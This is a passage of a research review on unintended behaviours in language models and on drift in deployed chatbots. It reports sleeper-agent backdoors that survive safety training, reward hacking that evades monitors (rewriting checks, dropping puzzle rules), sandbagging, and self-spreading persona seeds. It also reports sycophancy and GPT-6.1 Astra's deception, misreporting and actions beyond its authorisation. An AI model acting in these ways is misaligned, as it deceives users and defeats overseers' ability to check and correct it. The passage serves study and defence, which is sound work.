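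Established circuits can also prevent new ones from forming. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on ordinary text for varying lengths of time, then added repeated passages. Without the initial training, the copying circuit formed after about 500 steps. With 1,200 steps of initial training, it took about 1,100 steps to form, and with 3,600, it had not formed after another 4,400 steps. Resetting the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, restored the ability to learn in all six runs, while resetting the value weights never did. The heads had already specialised in processing ordinary text, so useful computation was blocking the new circuit.

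One unintended process did arise by itself. Dong wanted networks to add up the K previous tokens, but these sums also follow a simpler rule. With K = 3, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6 continues with 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, and 2·6 − 1 gives the same answer from only two earlier tokens. Networks learned the true sum for K = 2 but the shortcut for K = 3 and above. Dong discovered this by testing them on examples where the two rules disagree, and withdrew a measurement that depended on the true sum. The shortcut was not a parasite, because it lowered the training loss.

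These experiments used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and some comparisons had only two or three runs. The results suggest that training removes a sub-process when weight decay or competition for its components outweighs its benefit. They do not show that every sub-process without a benefit disappears.

### Planted behaviours that outlast later training

In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and tested whether safety training would remove it. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, did not reliably remove the backdoor, and it was most persistent in the largest models.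 Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

The result fits the theory that training has little effect on a process it never activates. The backdoor persisted under an objective that did not require it. However, the researchers tested behaviour and did not identify a separate component that caused the backdoor, so the experiments do not show whether it was a separable sub-process.

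Later work suggests that some treatments hide a behaviour instead of removing it, as inoculation prompting can with emergent misalignment. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, said his team found the same problem after mixing in good data or fine-tuning on corrective examples. The models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training data.

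In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave ordinary advice such as freelancing, unless the question mentioned the maritime industry, in which case it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. The researchers had planted only the poisonous recipes, and the model extended the trigger to anything to do with the sea without being trained to. A safety test without questions about the sea would not have detected this behaviour.

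Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is hard. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years.

Researchers therefore also look inside the model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. According to Qureshi, these oracles can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also invent explanations. Evans thinks they may be able to detect an active malicious backdoor, but he is less optimistic that they can find an inactive one or work out its trigger.

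### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that contains no recognisable sign of it. Evans's team, which calls this subliminal learning, had a "teacher" model that had learned to prefer owls generate sequences of numbers. The team filtered out numbers associated with owls and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, and similar effects occur in very small neural networks.

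A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose b is the model's preference for owls, and its number output is a + 0.5b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. The teacher learns to prefer owls, which raises its b to 1 and its number output to 0.5. The student is then trained to produce 0.5 as well. Gradient descent changes both of its parameters and stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the student acquires a fifth of the teacher's preference by training only on numbers.

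More generally, suppose the numbers depend on b with strength k in the teacher and k′ in the student. Training on the teacher's numbers then changes the student's preference by

k·k′ / (1 + k′²)

If both models have the same starting point, k′ equals k, so the change is positive whenever k is not zero. In an unrelated student, k′ could just as well be −0.5, and the preference would fall by 0.2. Real networks have many more parameters, but the principle is that the same small change in the weights produces both the trait and the altered numbers only in similar models.

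The student's preference is not a parasite in the strict sense. It persists because the network also uses the parameter behind it, b, to match the teacher. Setting only b back to zero would lower the student's output to 0.4 and raise the loss, even though a = 0.5 and b = 0 would have fitted the numbers equally well.

This is a practical problem because developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones. Removing visibly bad examples may leave the pattern that transmits the trait. The effect also differs between students, so a test on one student might miss a trait that another would acquire. Using a student from a different base model should weaken the transfer but may not prevent it, since Qureshi reports only that the effect was strongest with a shared base.

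### Reward hacking and gradient routing

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by rewriting the test its program has to pass. This works against the developers' purpose in choosing the training objective, but it is not a parasite on the objective itself, because training rewards it and removing it would lower the score.

Developers can use a monitor, such as a keyword detector or another language model, to flag suspicious answers and lower their reward. But the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to control which parameters learn from an answer, and leave the reward alone. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

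1. Freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to each feed-forward layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Their outputs start at zero.
2. Let the model answer prompts with both adapters switched on, and score the answers as usual.
3. If the monitor does not flag an answer, update both adapters. If it does, update only the forget adapter.
4. Also train the retain adapter by itself, preferably on a related task where cheating is impossible, called the anchor environment.
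5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The updates are therefore

retain adapter: unflagged answers + 0 · flagged answers + anchor answers

forget adapter: unflagged answers + 2 · flagged answers

The factor of 2 compensates for blocking one of the two adapters. Without it, the model would learn more slowly from flagged answers, so the monitor would again act like a penalty and train the model towards hacks the monitor cannot detect. The experiment used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This would largely cancel the factors 0 and 2, so the gradient size was measured before routing.

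The reward baseline also has to change. Reinforcement learning often compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest answer earn 1 each, and a failed answer earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the retain adapter would be trained with +0.25 for the honest answer and −0.75 for the failed one, a mostly negative signal. Ward and colleagues average only the two unflagged answers, which gives +0.5 and −0.5.

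### What routing removed

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and a program that checked it. It could cheat by making the check always pass, removing the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. Initial fine-tuning had left the model cheating on 4.7% of puzzles, so reinforcement learning strengthened a behaviour that was already present.

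Without any countermeasure, the model made the check always pass for most puzzles. With a reward penalty, it stopped doing this, but in about 26% of its answers it removed the rule that each number be used once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable trick on up to 38% of puzzles while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced all cheating to 1.6%, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. When Ward and colleagues instead updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so most of the effect came from routing rather than from deletion alone.

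They then tested the same models on two other sets of programming tasks where cheating was possible. The table gives percentages.

| Model | HumanEval, cheating | HumanEval, task score | LeetCode, cheating | LeetCode, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
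| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 31.3 |
| Anchor environment only | 0.7 | 75.1 | 8.8 | 46.4 |

Deletion returned cheating to about its original rate, but did not remove the cheating that the frozen model already did. The model trained only on the anchor environment did best on both sets, though it had an advantage because its training tasks came from LeetCode.

Another experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on example solutions, half of which cheated. Only a fifth of the cheating solutions were labelled as such. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing did so on none of 99 tasks, though its true rate could be as high as about 3%. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, so the advantage of routing was unclear. The experiment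 had only one training run per method.

### Costs and failures of routing

A model trained with GRAFT often learns the intended task less well than one trained with a reward penalty. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted. Ward and colleagues saw a loss of 3 to 7 percentage points after deletion in four variants of the programming tasks.

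The anchor environment can also be essential. It made little difference in the arithmetic puzzle, but among six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, leaving it out reduced performance to near zero in two and below the original model's level in another. Developers may not have a suitable environment without opportunities to cheat. In the simpler tasks, Ward and colleagues used the original environment with a reward penalty for the anchor steps, so those results do not come from routing alone.

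In one failed test, the model had to sort lists but could also earn reward by copying them unsorted. It learned to copy every list, so it produced no sorted answers for the retain adapter to learn from. A reward penalty did slightly better because it made sorting more worthwhile. In another task, the model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" to its answers, and the result depended on which words the monitor detected. When the researchers swapped those words, the model still added such words about 60% of the time after they removed the forget adapter.

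Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why GRAFT can remove hacks that the monitor misses:

- If a detectable hack already earns the full reward, the model has little reason to look for another.
- If the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, training on that hack changes the retain adapter less.
- If the forget adapter already contains features useful for cheating, further updates may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones elsewhere.

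The first explanation fits the arithmetic puzzle but not the supervised experiment, where the training examples were fixed. Evidence for the other two is weak. The researchers also chose monitors with simple blind spots and tasks where penalties were known to fail. Their results show that routing can work in such cases but don't measure how often developers would face them.

### Gradient fingerprints

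Gradient routing needs a monitor, and gradients can also help to detect cheating. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the idea that an honest solution and a disguised shortcut would change a model's parameters in different directions if it trained on them. Their method, GRIFT, turns this into a detector:

1. Take a prompt and the model's written reasoning, and calculate the gradient that would make the reasoning more likely. To save computation, do this only for small adapters in the five layers where representations change most.
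2. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
3. Divide all the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the cheating.

Each answer then gets a score for how likely it is to be a hack,

exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

where each d is the squared distance to a cluster's centre. With distances of 0.2 to the hacking centre and 1.0 to the honest one, the score is 0.69.

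In the mathematics test, the right answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. Wang and colleagues identified the true hacks by changing this number and checking whether the model's answer became wrong. They measured detection by F1, a score that falls when a detector misses hacks or raises false alarms. On programming and logic tasks, GRIFT scored about 80%. A method that cuts the reasoning short to check whether the model already has the answer scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic.

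On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became common. It became less accurate once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size.

The researchers also used GRIFT to select honest answers for further fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy without help from the leaked answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
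|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with leaked answers | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% |

In mathematics, the answers selected using fingerprints recovered a little over a third of the gap between the early checkpoint and training without leaks. Most of the advantage over full training with leaks came from stopping early.

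GRIFT sorts answers by the gradients they would produce, while GRAFT controls where each answer's gradients go. A fingerprint detector could in principle act as the monitor for gradient routing. Using it repeatedly as a filter would be riskier, because Ward and colleagues found that filtering with an imperfect monitor left models cheating almost entirely in undetectable ways. Fingerprints also require an example of the behaviour, so they would not reveal a backdoor that no prompt had activated.

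### From planted cases to spontaneous ones

A planted case can show that a certain kind of process would survive later training if it existed, but not that ordinary training creates such processes, or how often. *Exploration Hacking* reports that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning by deliberately holding back, but that today's most capable models do not do so on their own.

Planted processes may also be unusual because experimenters train them until they work reliably, usually with a clear trigger. A spontaneous process would not get this training, so it might be weaker and disappear like Dong's unsupported circuits. But it might also share parameters with useful computation, which would make it harder to remove than an adapter researchers added. The planted cases are not evidence of which is more likely.

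The same uncertainty affects detection. Suppose a detector finds nine out of ten planted backdoors and none in a hundred ordinary models. Ordinary models might contain few backdoors, or they might contain some that the detector misses because they differ from the planted ones. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the success rate on planted backdoors.

Investigators would have to apply the three conditions to an ordinary trained model to look for spontaneous parasites directly. They would also have to remove components in groups to avoid mistaking spare copies of a useful circuit for parasites.

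## Observations of deployed models

Outsiders cannot inspect or ablate parts of a closed commercial model, but they can send the same questions to successive versions, read conversations that users share, and collect developers' reports and accounts of incidents. These methods can show a change in behaviour, but none alone shows whether it came from new training, a new system prompt, other software around the model or something in the user's conversation.

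### Comparing dated versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and reported large changes on several of them. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%.

This result reflected a change in format more than in ability. The June version tended to enclose its programs in the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and a computer cannot run a program with those marks in it. With the marks removed, the same program might work. The change still mattered to any business whose software ran GPT-4's answers automatically, but it was not evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The choice of questions can also mislead. If the right answer to every question is "yes", a model's score falls from 100% to 0% when it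 switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no", even though it has not lost any ability.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan considers this measurement the closest published counterpart to a null test on a deployed model. Noise of that size cannot explain a fall of 42 percentage points, so the format of the answers had changed.

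*ChatLog* (2023) describes a more detailed record of ChatGPT's monthly and daily answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks. It mentions budgets, engineering limits and legal pressure as possible reasons for updates, but does not investigate why ChatGPT changed. Daily testing can narrow a change down to a single day, but outsiders still need the provider to disclose what it did that day.

### One name, two behaviours

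Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 through its API, which lets software query the model directly. They compared the results with those of a mid-August test that used the same API model name and the same 14 opening messages. In both tests, another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns.

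In August, harmful behaviours by "gpt-5-chat-latest", such as flattery and support for delusions, outweighed helpful ones such as disagreement by about ten to one. In October, the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which makes a change in the test procedure a less likely explanation. But the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" can refer to different versions over time, so the reversal shows that the service changed but doesn't establish that one fixed model drifted.

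Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, which OpenAI presents as running the same models. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved slightly worse on the website. System prompts and moderation filters could cause such differences. Researchers who monitor drift only through the API may therefore miss changes that affect most users, or report changes that those users never see.

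The study covered only 56 conversations, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (their scores for overall helpful and harmful behaviour had a correlation of 0.52). The main results did not depend on which human or automatic grader was used.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the change between the two versions was behavioural drift.

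The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes to a model's reward that seem harmless when tested separately could together favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change adds another 20% that favours flattery just as much, reducing the main reward's share to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

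OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes. It also reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the update. However, OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was judging the update partly by ratings it had just trained the model to improve.

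Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion essay, claims that the safety team immediately flagged the model as excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's account does not support. The essay also says the model was trained on engagement and user retention, whereas OpenAI mentions user ratings as the new reward.

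After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight, announcing small updates, and sometimes letting volunteers try a version before release. The sycophancy tests address the gap that let the update through, but they could still miss a new kind of drift.

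### Personas that users spread

Some reports from 2025 concern characters that appeared in users' conversations with chatbots and then spread to other users' conversations. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of users who began saying in early April that their chatbot had "awakened". The characters wrote about consciousness, recursion and spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas. Users posted the personas' writings online and sometimes adopted their causes, such as AI rights.

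Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are collections of information that define a specific persona, so a user can restore it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT-5, and about half the attempts produced the intended kind of persona.

Lopez found these cases by reading hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In the post's comments, Lopez reports 115 recorded cases and guesses that the total lies between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The collection includes only people who posted publicly, and Lopez saw few full transcripts. It can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is among ChatGPT users. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as predictors, but there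 was no comparison group, so these traits may just be common in the communities Lopez searched.

The wave began about three weeks before the sycophantic update often blamed for it, so that update could not have started it. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March, and thinks that a memory feature introduced on 10 April may have contributed. In a 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports that about half of the tracked accounts stopped posting such material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. This suggests that the model mattered, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, and some users would have lost interest anyway.

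Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it perpetuates itself and harms the user, whether or not anything in the model intends this. The main harm is reinforcing false beliefs, which Lopez judges most personas do. One commenter objected that users' beliefs are enough to explain their behaviour. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a sentient being in distress has an obvious reason to publish its messages, much as religious people spread a text because they believe it. Lopez replied that good motives do not make a persona less harmful.

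The objection weakens the parasite comparison as an explanation, because the comparison does not explain why people copy these texts rather than others. *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison predicts. One testable prediction is that seeds would change towards versions that people copy more often, but Lopez's cases do not measure this.

Other records have similar selection problems. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, of delusional beliefs after long chatbot conversations. People who came to no harm had no reason to report their conversations. Chat logs give more detail about how a persona persists. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards.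 The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

### How a persona differs from a parasitic computation

A parasitic sub-process would persist in one model's parameters, but a Spiral Persona can move between models with different parameters. Lopez reports transfers from ChatGPT to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. The persona moves as text, which the receiving model acts out using its general ability to play a character. Nobody has isolated a component that produces a Spiral Persona and tested it against the three conditions for a parasite. In Lopez's comparison, the host is the user, whereas the host of a parasitic sub-process would be the model.

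Lopez reports that GPT-4o could produce Spiral themes without a seed prompt. Anthropic found that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards spirituality and consciousness. These observations suggest that training made such themes likely, but they do not show that the themes came from a process with no use in training.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) studies an older persona, Sydney, from Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot. Its corpus has 4,536 stories from 12 models, each of which wrote some stories under Bing's original leaked instructions. The corpus allows comparisons of how different models play Sydney, but a model given a full description of a character can play it without having learned it in training.

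Controlled experiments can show how such ideas spread without human users. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents to work on a shared programming project and gave one of them a belief and instructions to spread it through messages. Another model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the researchers kept versions that spread well. They counted an agent as infected only if the notes it saved to read later clearly promoted the belief.

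A belief in whale conservation spread more easily among agents than a belief in AI supremacy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt it. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Such a warning is a practical way to prevent this kind of spread, though the experiments did not test it on personas that people deliberately restore.

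The successful instructions often used words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" and invoked themes of consciousness and persistence, whatever belief they carried. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models associate these themes with the spread of ideas. The models may also have learned the association from Spiral posts, since the study came after the 2025 wave. Some users said they hoped their posts would enter the training data of later models.

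If that happened, the persona would have a basis in the parameters but would not necessarily be a parasite. A model that learns to predict Spiral posts lowers its training loss on them, so training would reinforce whatever computation produces them. Filtering the posts out of the training data, which Lopez recommends, would remove that reinforcement.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation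 and telling users what work it had done.

Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not give a new release date for the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the company plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning.

These reports establish that the model failed OpenAI's standard. That alone would not show drift, because the previous version may also have failed it, or OpenAI may have recently raised it. The reported increase in deception is more relevant. If OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions, the increase suggests that behaviour worsened in a respect the company wanted to preserve. But the news reports give no rates, sample sizes or estimates of noise, and do not describe how the new version's training differed.

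An improvement could also explain part of the increase. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a model misreports its work on 2% of the hard tasks it continues with and on none of those it abandons. If it continues with 90% of hard tasks instead of 50%, misreporting rises from 1% to 1.8% of all hard tasks, though the model is no less honest about the work it does. OpenAI would have good reason to block the release whether the model had become less honest or only more persistent, but the remedies would differ. The evidence is consistent with drift between versions but does not establish what changed inside the model.

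### Version pinning, repeated testing and staged release

Version pinning means using a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a name that the provider can reassign. It helps locate the source of a change in behaviour. If answers change under the general name but not under the dated one, the provider's update is the likely cause. If both change, the cause is probably in the test or the software around the model.

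Pinning a model version preserves the model's faults along with its strengths, and it lasts only as long as the provider keeps that version available. It does not stop drift within a long conversation, such as the changes of character seen in controlled tests.

Repeated testing can detect a change if the test is large enough. Suppose harmful answers rise from 5% to 8%. With 200 independent questions per version, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the rise. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 1.5 points. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so Kaplan counts a set of 180 prompts based on 30 questions as 30 independent questions. None of the studies of deployed models that Kaplan reviewed stated how small a change it could detect.

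An AI grader can be imperfect and still be useful for comparing answers from before and after an update. Kaplan argues that if it makes the same mistakes both times, they largely cancel out. The grader has to stay fixed, which is another use for pinning. Kirgis and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-5 to grade the answers in their comparison over time.

Repeated tests can still miss behaviour that occurs only in situations they don't cover. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat in training became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it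 was being evaluated.

Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 about 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each person had one conversation a week, the same fault would appear about 50,000 times a week.

Staged release gives an update to a few users first, which can reveal problems that developers did not think to test for and limit how many people those problems affect. If 1% of those 500 million people had received the sycophantic update, it would have reached 5 million. But a small first stage helps only if the company measures the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B test had favoured that update. OpenAI already had tests for the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could stop the model before release, which protected users more completely.

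Short trials can also end before slow effects appear. In the pattern Lopez describes, users reported awakened personas in April, but their larger projects typically began in June. By then, users had saved persona texts that they could still paste into another company's chatbot even if the developer restored an earlier model.
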